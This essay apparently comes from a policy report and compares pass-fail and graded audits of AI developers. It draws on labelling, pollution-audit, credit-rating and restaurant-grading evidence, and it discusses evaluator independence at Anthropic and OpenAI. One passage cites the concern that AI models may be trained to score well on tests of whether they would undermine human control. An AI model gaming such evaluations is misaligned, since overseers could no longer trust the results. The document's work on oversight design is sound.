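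Over time, the share of models at the legal minimum fell and the share at the Energy Star threshold grew, so none of this makes the programme a failure. Houde calls its economic effectiveness ambiguous, and he had no similar market with a graded label to compare it with.

### Cereal just under Chile's limits

Chile used a bar to mark bad products instead of good ones. Since June 2016, packaged food has had to carry a warning label for each limit it exceeds on sugar, salt, saturated fat or energy. The first limits included 22.5 grams of sugar and 350 kilocalories per 100 grams, and stricter limits followed in 2018 and 2019.

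Barahona, Otero and Otero (2023), in *Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies*, studied 94 breakfast cereals. They compared nutritional information from before and after the first limits and used sales records from Walmart's Chilean stores. Sales of labelled cereals fell by an average of 26.4% relative to unlabelled ones, so manufacturers had a lot to gain from avoiding a label.

| | Over the limit in 2016 | Under it by 2018 | Of those, close to the limit |
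|---|---|---|---|
| Calories | 55 cereals | 13 | 8 |
| Sugar | 27 cereals | 9 | 6 |

Average sugar content, weighted by sales before the law, fell by 11.5%, and average calorie content by 2.8%. Most cereals over a limit stayed over it. The researchers' model of the market predicts that cereals close to the limit are the most likely to change, which matches what companies did. A cereal far above the limit is in the same position as the developer at 30 in the worked example.

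Some manufacturers still made large changes. The cereals that ended up bunched at the sugar limit had, on average, 8.2 grams less sugar per 100 grams than before. Bunching can look like minimal effort even when it follows a large improvement, so an auditor who finds many AI developers just above a bar also needs to know where they started.

#### The best place for the limit

Barahona and colleagues used their model to estimate that the law's benefit to consumers was worth $0.27 per person a year if recipes and prices stayed fixed, and $0.46 if manufacturers could change both. Much of the benefit therefore came from changes that companies made to avoid the warning.

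The researchers then used a simplified version of the model to find the best sugar limit. If companies couldn't change their recipes, the best limit would be 16.5 grams per 100 grams, because it best helps shoppers tell existing cereals apart. If companies could change them, the best limit would be 8.5 grams, and consumers would gain 20% more than with the 16.5-gram limit.

For AI too, a bar that neatly separates today's good developers from the bad ones may be too low to get the most improvement from them. But the lower sugar limit works because manufacturers can afford to meet it. If nobody knows how to build a safeguard that meets a higher bar, raising the bar will make more developers fail without improving their safeguards.

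The study also compares warning labels, which depend on a threshold, with a tax on every gram of sugar, which works more like a scale because it rewards each reduction, however sugary the cereal. In the simulation, the best tax was 31% more effective than the best label at reducing sugar intake, but consumers gained 29.5% less from it, even with the tax revenue returned to them. Labels have the advantage of changing only misinformed shoppers' choices, while a tax raises the price for everyone. The ranking changes under other assumptions about hidden health costs and the value of tax revenue.

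This comparison gives some support to using a scale to reduce total harm. However, a sugar tax costs the manufacturer sales whether or not shoppers know how much sugar they are eating. A graded audit report puts no such financial pressure on a developer unless buyers or regulators make money depend on the grade.

The response also depends on the product. Barahona, Otero and colleagues (2025) looked beyond cereal in *Food Labeling Policies* and found that consumers' sugar intake fell by 9% and calorie intake by 6%. Bunching varied widely between foods, consistent with differences in the cost of changing a recipe. An AI developer can rewrite an incident procedure in a week, but better protection for model weights may take years, so one bar could produce quick compliance on the procedure and none on security.

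### The EU energy label and its crowded top grades

As products improve, they can crowd into the top of a scale, as they did on the EU's energy label. The label originally ran from A to G. As appliances became more efficient, the A class filled up, and the EU added A+, A++ and A+++ above it. By 2017, more than 90% of the refrigerators and washing machines sold were in those three classes.

Shoppers then struggled to tell a very good appliance from a mediocre one. From March 2021, the EU put refrigerators, washing machines, dishwashers and televisions back on a scale from A to G with much stricter requirements. It meant to leave the A class nearly empty at first. The same refrigerator might drop from A+++ to C.

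The label and the EU's rising legal minimum both helped fill the upper classes, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. By 2014, an ordinary refrigerator had to reach A+ to be sold, which meant that a grade that sounded excellent was the lowest a shopper could find.

Under the current rules, the European Commission reviews an energy label's scale if it estimates that 30% of the units sold are in class A and further progress is likely, or that half are in A and B. The new classes are supposed to last about ten years. AI safeguards and attacks on them change much faster, so a grading scheme for AI would need more frequent revisions. A pass-fail bar also goes out of date, but it is easier to notice that everyone passes than that results are slowly drifting into the top grades.

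Revising the criteria makes grades harder to compare over time. A developer that falls from a B to a D may have become careless, or the assessor may have tightened the criteria. Grading every developer under both the old and the new criteria for one year would show how much of the change came from the revision.

### Three years of transparency scores

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run mainly from Stanford University, is one of the few graded measures of AI companies with several years of results. It scores companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose, such as the sources of their training data or their tests for risks, with one point for each yes. The table combines results from *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025).

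| Edition | Companies | Average score | Top score | Main source of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Researchers' search of public information |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports from the companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40.69 | 95 | Reports from seven companies, researchers' search for six |

The rise in scores in 2024 is the best sign that the index changed behaviour. The questions were the same as in 2023, and all eight companies in both editions improved. Companies published new information on an average of 16.6 questions, in reports that the researchers had asked for, so the index prompted some disclosure. But asking for reports would have raised scores even if the companies hadn't cared about their rank, because it gave them a convenient place to answer.

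The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because the researchers replaced 55 of the questions, changed 36 and kept nine unchanged. They also made some stricter. Earlier editions gave a point for any clear description of a model's capabilities, while the new one requires a list of those that the company specifically trained for. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the project's own page, summarises the result as "Companies score worse this year", but Stanford University (2025) advises readers to keep the new criteria in mind when they compare the averages.

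Part of the decline came from companies disclosing less. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. Among companies in both editions, Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. They all faced the same stricter questions, which may have affected some more than others but can't easily explain such large differences.

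The number of companies submitting reports also fell, from fourteen in 2024 to seven of the 23 that the researchers contacted in 2025. The researchers scored six others from public information. The remaining ten, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, got no score. One company said its team was too busy. The refusals fit the problem that Harbaugh and Rasmusen describe, in which a fine-grained public grade gives companies that expect a poor result a reason to stay away, but they could have other causes.

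#### The large developers in the middle

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle in 2025, far below IBM's 95 and well above the 14 that xAI and Midjourney received. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a bad score but gain little from an excellent one. If so, they treat the scale as a bar that they pass by staying away from the bottom, and they would respond much less to the upper boundaries than the developers in the worked example do.

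IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs took the top three places. All three sell mainly to businesses, which may ask more questions before they buy. But Wan and colleagues conclude that the scores mostly reflect how much each company prioritizes transparency, rather than industry-wide pressure.

A company's score also depends on how much effort it puts into the index itself. After seeing their initial scores, companies could correct or add to their answers, and the average final score was 9.71 points higher. Part of that gain came from useful new disclosure. By the end, eight of the thirteen companies disclosed measures to protect their model weights, and Wan and colleagues say that some did so because of the index. But a developer can earn that point by describing its security without improving it.

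Nobody knows what companies would have disclosed if Stanford had published no index, or had published a list of passes and fails instead. New laws, copyright lawsuits and fiercer competition also affected disclosure during the same three years. The scores can show that a company responded to a particular request, but they can't show that the scale caused the overall rise or fall in disclosure. Changes in AI Safety Index scores can't show that the scale caused them either.

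### What developers did after outside findings

*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a Belfer Center study published in November 2026, addresses safety more directly because it looks for fixes instead of disclosures. Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about advanced models.

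The researchers picked out 211 unfavourable findings that concerned an identifiable model or developer and might count as a safety hazard under developers' own frameworks. Of these, 179 met their criteria for a significant risk. They then searched for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access. A response counted only if the company had documented it publicly and explicitly linked it to the finding.

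The researchers found no such response to 154 of the 179, or 86%. Governments did little more, with some documented effect on policy for 40 of the 211 findings and binding action in only one case.

Companies may have fixed some of the problems in the 86%. A developer may fix a weakness quietly to avoid drawing attackers' attention or admitting fault, or it may include the fix in its next model without naming the evaluator. Some of the fixes in the remaining 14% might have happened anyway, since a company that credits an outside finding may already have known about the problem and planned to repair it. Public records can't show how often either happens.

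The figures also can't show whether a verdict or a grade would have worked better, because they don't compare similar problems reported in different forms. Even if they did, evaluators might issue verdicts mainly for severe and obvious problems, which companies would be more likely to fix however the evaluator worded the finding.

Still, most of the evaluators in the Belfer study had no power to impose any loss on a developer, whereas a Chilean cereal manufacturer that stayed over the limit could expect to lose about a quarter of its sales relative to unlabelled rivals. The Belfer researchers therefore recommend formal rules for access, response, repair and follow-up, modelled on the oversight of industries such as food, drugs and transport. Those rules would be needed with either form of finding, since a reward of zero in the worked example leaves all three developers where they started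 whether the auditor uses a bar or a scale.

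## Whether assessors can grade consistently and resist pressure

The worked examples assume that auditors measure quality correctly. In practice, an auditor can get a result wrong through an honest mistake or because someone wants a better result. Honest mistakes can make results too high or too low, so a second opinion helps to correct them. Pressure from the auditee pushes results upwards, and a second auditor who hopes to win the same client will face it too.

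### Honest error at a bar and on a scale

Suppose an assessor's scores out of 100 carry a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points, so about two-thirds fall within 5 points of the true score. A developer whose true score is 72 should pass a bar of 70, but it would fail about 34% of the time because the error would lower its score by more than 2 points.

The table compares two remedies. Averaging four independent assessments halves the error. Raising the passing score to 78 leaves a safety margin above the true requirement of 70.

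| True score | Fails after one assessment | Fails on the average of four | Fails after one, with a pass mark of 78 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 84% | 98% | Over 99% |
| 68 | 66% | 79% | 98% |
| 72 | 34% | 21% | 88% |
| 75 | 16% | 2% | 73% |
| 80 | 2% | Under 1% | 34% |

With the safety margin, a developer at 68 almost never passes, but most developers at 72 or 75 fail even though they deserve to pass. A regulator might accept that for weapons safeguards but not for record-keeping. Averaging four assessors' scores reduces errors both above and below the pass mark, but it requires four audits and works only if the assessors make different mistakes. If all four rely on the same flawed test, averaging won't correct the error.

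A scale produces more errors than a bar, and smaller ones. If developers' true scores range evenly from 0 to 100, a single bar puts about 4% of them on the wrong side. Four grade boundaries 20 points apart put about 16% in the wrong grade, almost always the next one up or down. Suppose again that a pass is worth $10 million and each of the four boundaries $2.5 million. The average amount that goes astray is then the same under both rules:

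4% × $10 million = 16% × $2.5 million = $0.4 million per developer.

The bar concentrates that loss on a few developers, and the scale spreads it over many.

Agreement between assessors is a poor way to compare pass-fail and graded schemes. Two honest assessors with the same 5-point error would disagree on whether to pass roughly 6% of developers and on what grade to give roughly 23%. The pass-fail scheme therefore looks more consistent, even though both schemes use the same scores.

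A result very close to a threshold is uncertain even when the measurement is good. For example, METR estimated that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.97, against a threshold of 2. If that estimate had a standard deviation of only 0.1, there would still be a 38% chance that the true figure was above 2. According to Brinsa, METR thought readers would have learned more if Anthropic had described the figure as about 2 rather than below 2.

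### How often experts agree about AI safety work

Nobody knows whether 5 points is a realistic error for an AI audit. An August 2026 study of research proposals, *TASTE*, gives one indication of how far expert judgements differ. Baig, Joren and Benton wanted to test whether AI models can judge ideas for safety research, and first had to find out how well people do it.

Baig and colleagues recruited ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience. Four researchers scored each of 135 proposals written by an AI model from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and could revise their scores. To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues checked whether researchers from different pairs ranked the same two proposals in the same order. Guessing would produce agreement half the time.

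| Judgements compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| After discussion, researcher strongly confident | 68% |
| The same, with scores at least two points apart | 83% |

The last figure rests on fewer than 20 comparisons. For the final benchmark of 92 pairs, which also compares proposals on different questions, Baig and colleagues estimate agreement at 77%. The researchers selected these pairs because someone was confident and saw a clear difference, so the 77% doesn't measure how often safety experts agree in general. On the full set, the experts agreed about as often as they would by chance.

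Transcripts of the discussions suggest why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal, which more time or a clearer document could prevent. Different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would work on future models, accounted for 23%. Another 21% came from weighing importance, novelty and feasibility differently. An audit scheme can set these weights in advance, but it can't settle by rule how future AI systems will behave.

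The results slightly support using wide grades rather than narrow ones, because other researchers agreed with a confident expert more often when that expert had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They also support letting assessors record how confident they are. Discussion did not increase agreement when the results were not filtered by confidence.

Auditors may do better than this. The schedule allowed about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and a commenter on the announcement of *TASTE* doubted that anyone could form a considered opinion in that time. An audit takes weeks, and many of its questions are more factual, such as whether a company ran a test before releasing a model. But adequacy reviews are closer to what the ten researchers did, since a reviewer has to judge whether an argument about future risk is sound.

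Using AI models to do the grading would not yet solve the problem. The best model in the study matched the experts' choices 60% of the time. Reversing the order of two proposals shifted models' stated preferences by up to 25 percentage points, so an assessor who uses AI to compare companies' documents needs to run each comparison in both orders.

Public grades of AI companies are harder to check for consistency. The Future of Life Institute, for example, keeps its experts' individual grades confidential. METR discloses a little more about disagreement among its assessors. In its November assessment of Anthropic, it attributed a central conclusion about the speed of progress to most, but not all, of the staff involved. Publishing the spread of grades beside the average would take a grader very little work and would let readers see which differences between companies are smaller than the differences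 between experts.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on pressure comes from factories in western India, where Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with Gujarat's state pollution regulator (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited in three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's air and water, and sent the readings to the regulator. The safeguards looked strict. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

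The prices suggested that many auditors were not taking all the measurements they reported. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but the researchers estimated that a proper one cost about 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study.

The researchers took 473 plants and randomly placed about half of them under a new arrangement with four parts:

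- **Assignment:** the researchers chose each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- **Payment:** a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the readings.
- **Back-checks:** staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
- **Accuracy pay:** in the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

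Near the end, the colleges also took repeat readings at plants under the old arrangement, where auditors did not expect them. The table shows the share of plants with readings for airborne particles between 75% and 100% of the legal limit.

| | Auditor's reading | Repeat reading |
|---|---|---|
| Old arrangement | 73% | 19% |
| New arrangement | 39% | 14% |

The auditors' readings bunched just below the limit, but the repeat readings did not. Both would have bunched if plants had cleaned up just enough to comply, or if officials had set the limit at a level that most plants already met, so neither of these innocent causes explains the bunching. Under the old arrangement, auditors reported only 7% of plants above the particle limit, while the repeat readings showed 59% above it. Auditors also had a reason to choose figures just inside the limit, which were less likely to attract the regulator's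 attention than a pass by a wide margin.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old arrangement falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant. The new arrangement reduced false passes by about 80%, though some bunching remained. This improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors, because several audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time and reported more pollution when someone other than the plant had chosen and paid them.

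Duflo and colleagues can't separate the effects of the four parts, because they introduced them all together. They also doubt that each would work alone. Central payment without assignment, for instance, would leave plants free to look for a lenient auditor. Weaker evidence suggests that accuracy pay in particular had an effect. Reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonuses began, but not elsewhere.

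#### What the plants did next

After the regulator began receiving more honest reports, the plants' average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations. The drop was mostly in water pollution and mostly at the dirtiest plants. The regulator had real power over the plants, and in the year before the experiment it had cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of those in the study.

Yet the share of readings within the legal limits rose by only about 3 percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance. In practice, the regulator saved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so the worst polluters gained by polluting less even if they stayed above it. Anyone who looked only at passes and fails would have concluded that the reform did almost nothing for the environment.

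Auditors' reports in Gujarat had always contained exact measurements, about as fine a scale as one can imagine, but this didn't keep the auditors honest. The researchers got better reports by changing who chose, paid and checked the auditors, while keeping both the measurements and the limits that served as the pass mark.

AI developers are very different from small textile plants, and the authors warn that their results may not carry over to other industries. The biggest difference is that an engineering college can remeasure the particles in a chimney a few days after the auditor and expect a similar answer. A back-check on an AI audit could repeat a model's tests, but there is no instrument for checking a judgement that a company's safety culture is adequate.

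### Credit ratings and the best of three

Credit ratings offer a second test of whether more grades protect against pressure. The large agencies grade bonds on about twenty levels, from AAA down to default. Since the 1970s, the companies that issue bonds have usually paid for the ratings. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave their top grade to many mortgage-backed securities that later collapsed.

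A collapse alone doesn't prove that anyone gave in to pressure, since honest analysts also failed to foresee the crisis. Two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite come closer to separating pressure from honest error. Griffin and Tang (2011) studied how one agency assessed collateralised debt obligations, which are securities built from bundles of debts. Its internal surveillance team judged them more accurately than the team that dealt with clients, and the gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies, where issuers paid one agency and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

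An older change in who paid for bond ratings gives a cleaner comparison. In the early 1970s, Moody's already charged issuers while Standard & Poor's still charged investors. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) found that Moody's rated the same bonds higher than Standard & Poor's did. After Standard & Poor's began to charge issuers in 1974, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared, even though the grading scale had not changed.

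Issuers can also get inflated ratings from agencies that are completely honest. An issuer can ask several agencies for a provisional rating and hire only the most favourable, a practice called rating shopping. Return to the assessors with a 5-point error and a developer whose true score is 68. One assessor would pass it at a bar of 70 about 34% of the time. If the developer can try three independent assessors and show the public only the best result, its chance of a pass is:

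1 − 0.655³ ≈ 0.72, or about 72%.

Here 0.655 is the chance that a single assessor fails the developer.

On a numerical scale, the same practice adds about 4 points to the average published score. Shopping turns honest error into a systematic bias in the developer's favour, and developers gain more from it when assessors are less accurate. More accurate tests would therefore reduce the problem even if developers kept the right to choose.

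This evidence suggests that distortion comes mainly from clients choosing and paying their assessors, and it gives no sign that extra grades protect against it. But neither the Gujarat experiment nor the bond studies varied the number of grades, so they can't show whether the number matters. An assessor with twenty grades to choose from can do a client a small favour that is hard to detect, while one with two grades can help only clients near the pass mark, but each favour is large. Which does more damage probably depends on whether users of the rating care most about a single threshold, as many bond investors do about the one between "investment grade" and "junk".

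### Who controls what AI evaluators publish

AI developers influence the published report as well as the finding. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) then reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

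The companies' stated worry was that evaluators working inside one company might carry its trade secrets to a rival. One of the people told Reuters about two ideas for preventing this. Company staff would watch the evaluators as they worked, and nobody embedded at one company could work at another at the same time. The second idea would make it harder for one team to apply the same standard to several developers, as consistent grading requires.

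Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October. Anthropic replied that evaluators it already knew decided their own methods, their findings and what to publish, but that it kept the right to approve reports from new firms until they had learned how its models work. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports, only to remove secret details, and that evaluators could disclose large cuts.

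A right to approve new evaluators is a serious weakness. A new firm has less reputation to lose than an established one and more to gain from a renewed contract, so it is more likely to soften a finding without being asked.

#### METR's terms at Anthropic

Two days after the Reuters report, Anthropic announced better terms for METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that METR staff get access similar to an employee's and that METR will publish its risk assessment results. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people from METR received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

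METR describes the redaction terms for its November assessment of the speed of AI research at Anthropic. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any findings depended significantly on it. METR published its main conclusions freely and listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

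That reason is plausible, because competitors would want details of how a company speeds up its research. But readers need the same details to check the conclusion. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator might have read it differently. Such redactions affect verdicts and grades equally, because the public has to trust whoever reached the conclusion. A five-point scale makes that conclusion more detailed but no easier to check.

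OpenAI's terms are similar. In November it announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication. Of these three limits, the agreed scope may matter most, because an assessor can't report a weakness in an area it never examined.

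#### Is METR independent enough?

Nearly everything known about these arrangements comes from the companies and the evaluators, and both have an interest in presenting them as sound. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

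METR's record is some evidence that an evaluator can resist pressure to please the company it reviews. METR said publicly that one of Anthropic's reports did not support its own conclusion, and in its November review it found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed a threshold the company said it hadn't reached. But METR agreed each time with Anthropic's overall risk rating, so outsiders can't tell whether it would publish a disagreement about that rating, which matters most to the company.

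Social ties also affect consistency. Some of the ten researchers in the *TASTE* study came from the centre where METR works. If the people who know enough to assess AI developers mostly train and work together, they may agree more often than outsiders would, partly because they share assumptions. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long funded work on the risks of advanced AI.

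### Choosing, paying and accrediting assessors

Gujarat's reforms suggest starting with who selects the auditor. Illinois leaves that choice to the developer. It already bans fees that depend on the result, but plants in Gujarat got lenient audits without offering an explicit bonus, because an auditor known for leniency could expect more clients. A state agency could instead keep a list of qualified firms and assign one to each developer, who would have a limited right to object to a firm that also works for a rival.

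Central payment would be cheap by the industry's standards. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderately deep audit costs about $1 million. The Illinois law covers only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a $1 million fee paid into a common fund would take less than 0.2% of each one's revenue. The harder problem is political. The Gujarat study stated in 2013 that its authors knew of no enacted reform anywhere that fundamentally changed auditors' incentives. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

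Anthropic accepts part of the argument. In its October announcement, it says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, or depend on it financially or operationally. But Anthropic is paying for the work of its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, which is part of the consultancy Accenture. The Next Web reports that Anthropic acknowledged in its announcement that this is not how evaluation should work.

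Donations are another source of money. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, enough to pay for dozens of audits at the price above. But donors can have their own views about AI, and they can stop giving, so donations may not last as long as a levy.

The companies prefer a body closer to the industry. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). Brokerage firms fund that authority, and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees it. Leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body to test advanced models before release. Shared funding would make an assessor less dependent on any one developer, but all the developers would still benefit from an easy standard, so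 the government overseer would need real power to reject it.

Government assessors face political pressure. The US Commerce Department has an independent centre for AI standards and testing, CAISSI. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the centre's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. An administration that wants to help one company or punish another could influence a grade as effectively as a client can. Fixed terms of office and published methods would protect government assessors better than changing who pays them.

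Accreditation, in which an outside body approves assessors, can screen for conflicts of interest and basic competence, but it is less clear whether it can screen for accuracy. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". She argues that no settled method exists for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies may have trained their models to do well on the tests that do exist. An accreditor can test a chemist's accuracy with a sample of known purity, but there is no equivalent sample for the risk of losing control of an AI system.

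Cotra would rather make the evidence itself public, so that many people can debate it and develop better methods. That conflicts with the redactions companies insist on. A partial solution is to give a second team, which the developer did not choose, the full confidential file for a random fifth of the findings and have it grade them without seeing the first team's results. If the teams disagree but each is more generous about equally often, the criteria are probably too vague. Pressure is the more likely explanation if the first team is nearly always more generous.

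## Whether the public, buyers and regulators act on grades

An accurate grade from an independent auditor is of little use if readers ignore it or treat it as a plain pass. Grades beyond pass and fail help people choosing between two companies that both passed, and people whose own minimum differs from the official one. Someone who only wants to know whether a company complies with the law learns no more from an A than from a pass. The longest record of how readers respond to grades comes from restaurants, which some local governments have graded since the 1940s.

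### Los Angeles puts grades in restaurant windows

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station aired hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later, the county voted to make restaurants display their inspection results. Inspectors already scored every restaurant out of 100. From January 1998, they also issued a card showing an A for 90 or more, a B for 80 to 89, a C for 70 to 79, or the score itself for anything below 70. The county could close a restaurant that scored below 60 twice in a row, so restaurants had to meet a minimum standard as well as being graded.

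Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, compared inspection scores, sales tax records and hospital admissions before and after the change. They reported three effects:

- **Scores:** inspection scores rose by 5.3% where display was compulsory and by 3.9% where it was still voluntary.
- **Sales:** before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to changes in its hygiene. With compulsory cards, revenue rose by 5.7% at A restaurants and 0.7% at B restaurants, and fell by 1% at C restaurants.
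- **Illness:** hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by about 20%.

Average revenue was roughly $260,000 a year, so an A instead of a B was worth about $13,000. With that much at stake, inspectors might have graded more generously while kitchens stayed the same. The fall in illness was the main evidence that restaurants had become cleaner.

That evidence has not held up. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and added laboratory reports of illness. It showed that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history hit the south of the state just before Los Angeles introduced grades. The main source appears to have been contaminated eggs from one large ranch. The table shows reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people in Los Angeles and in neighbouring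 Orange County, which did not grade restaurants.

| Year | Los Angeles | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (grades begin in Los Angeles) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

The original study compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, including northern counties that the outbreak had largely missed. Ho and colleagues reran its method as if the other southern counties had introduced grades in 1998, and got much the same "effect" there. They also found that the original model assumed that foodborne and other digestive illnesses followed the same trend in the comparison area. When they dropped that assumption and used southern counties for comparison, the effect disappeared.

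In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their original conclusion. They reported that the decline in Los Angeles was large compared with central and northern California but not significant compared with the rest of southern California. The southern comparison is fairer because those counties went through the same outbreak. Grading in Los Angeles could also have improved kitchens in neighboring Orange County, for instance through chains with restaurants in both counties, but cases in Orange County had been falling since 1996.

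Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the effects on scores and sales, so the evidence that diners responded to the cards still stands. But Los Angeles moved from no display to letter grades, which can't show whether a "pass" sign would have worked as well. Officials elsewhere acted on the illness figure long before anyone checked it. Nearly 30 jurisdictions adopted restaurant grading after 2003, and the figure came up in 61% of the debates that Ho and colleagues identified.

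### When an A tells diners little

A grade can also lose its meaning because of how inspectors award it. *Fudging the Nudge* (Ho, 2012) examined more than 700,000 restaurant inspections in ten US jurisdictions. In San Diego nearly every restaurant had an A, so diners learned little more from the grade than they would have from a pass. In New York a good score did not meaningfully predict how clean a restaurant would be later. Letter grading there had not discernibly reduced foodborne illness, and it diverted inspectors from more serious hazards to resolving disputes over grades.

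In a survey cited by CityHealth, which promotes health policies in US cities, 88% of New Yorkers who had seen a restaurant grade said they considered it when deciding where to eat. But *Is Public Grading Worth the Costs?* (2015), a draft evaluation from New York University, found mostly little or no effect on sales, although compliance improved after the city introduced grades. People may overstate how much a grade influences them, or they may consider it and then eat at their usual place.

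An experiment in San Francisco suggests that a pass-fail threshold can add to the effect of graded scores. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that when the review site Yelp posted the city's hygiene scores, purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to those with higher scores. When the researchers added an alert only for restaurants below the city's threshold for "poor" conditions, purchase intentions fell by a further 9%. The alert used the city's existing threshold, so it probably worked by making the result harder to miss. Restaurants that got an alert were also less likely to get a second one.

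### Pass in Scotland, 0 to 5 in the rest of the UK

The United Kingdom comes closest to a direct comparison of graded and pass-fail findings. Food businesses in England, Wales and Northern Ireland get a hygiene rating from 0 (urgent improvement necessary) to 5 (very good), while those in Scotland get either "Pass" or "Improvement Required". According to Craft Butchers' *Food Hygiene Information Scheme*, a trade body's account, the Food Standards Agency's board recommended in December 2008, after a two-year pilot, that Scotland keep the two-result format. Scotland also has a separate Eat Safe Award for businesses that aim higher than the law requires, according to Food Standards Scotland's *Food Hygiene Information Scheme*.

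*The Food Hygiene Rating Scheme and the Food Hygiene Information Scheme* (Vegeris, 2015) brings together the findings of an official evaluation. Researchers compared local authorities that launched a scheme in 2010/11 with others that had not yet launched one, and estimated what compliance would have been without it. The table shows the results for the 0-to-5 scheme.

| Share of food businesses | Estimated without the scheme | With the scheme |
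|---|---|---|
| Rated 3 or above, after one year | 89.0% | 91.0% |
| Rated 5, after two years | 51.4% | 54.7% |
| Rated 0 or 1, after one year | 7.7% | 5.8% |
| Rated 0 or 1, after two years | 6.4% | 4.7% |

Businesses improved at both ends of the scale, but by the second year the effect on the share rated 3 or above could have been due to chance. The estimates for Scotland also showed improvement, but all could have been due to chance. The effect on illness was unclear everywhere. Reports of food poisoning in England and Wales fell for only one year, and the researchers found no effect on salmonella or campylobacter.

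These results don't show that the 0-to-5 scale worked better than Scotland's pass. An effect can be statistically significant in one place and not in another even if it is the same size in both, and Scotland has only 32 local authorities, which makes a small effect hard to detect. Scotland's scheme was also less well known. In November 2013 about 9% of Scottish consumers knew of it, compared with 37% for the 0-to-5 scheme. Among food businesses, 67% knew of Scotland's scheme and over 90% knew of the 0-to-5 scheme.

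Publicity may explain much of that difference. In a 2012 survey, 6% of people in Scotland had ever checked a hygiene certificate or sticker before deciding to eat somewhere, compared with 11% in England and 27% in Northern Ireland. England and Northern Ireland used the same scale, but Northern Ireland had advertised it heavily. The gap between those two countries was three times the gap between England and Scotland.

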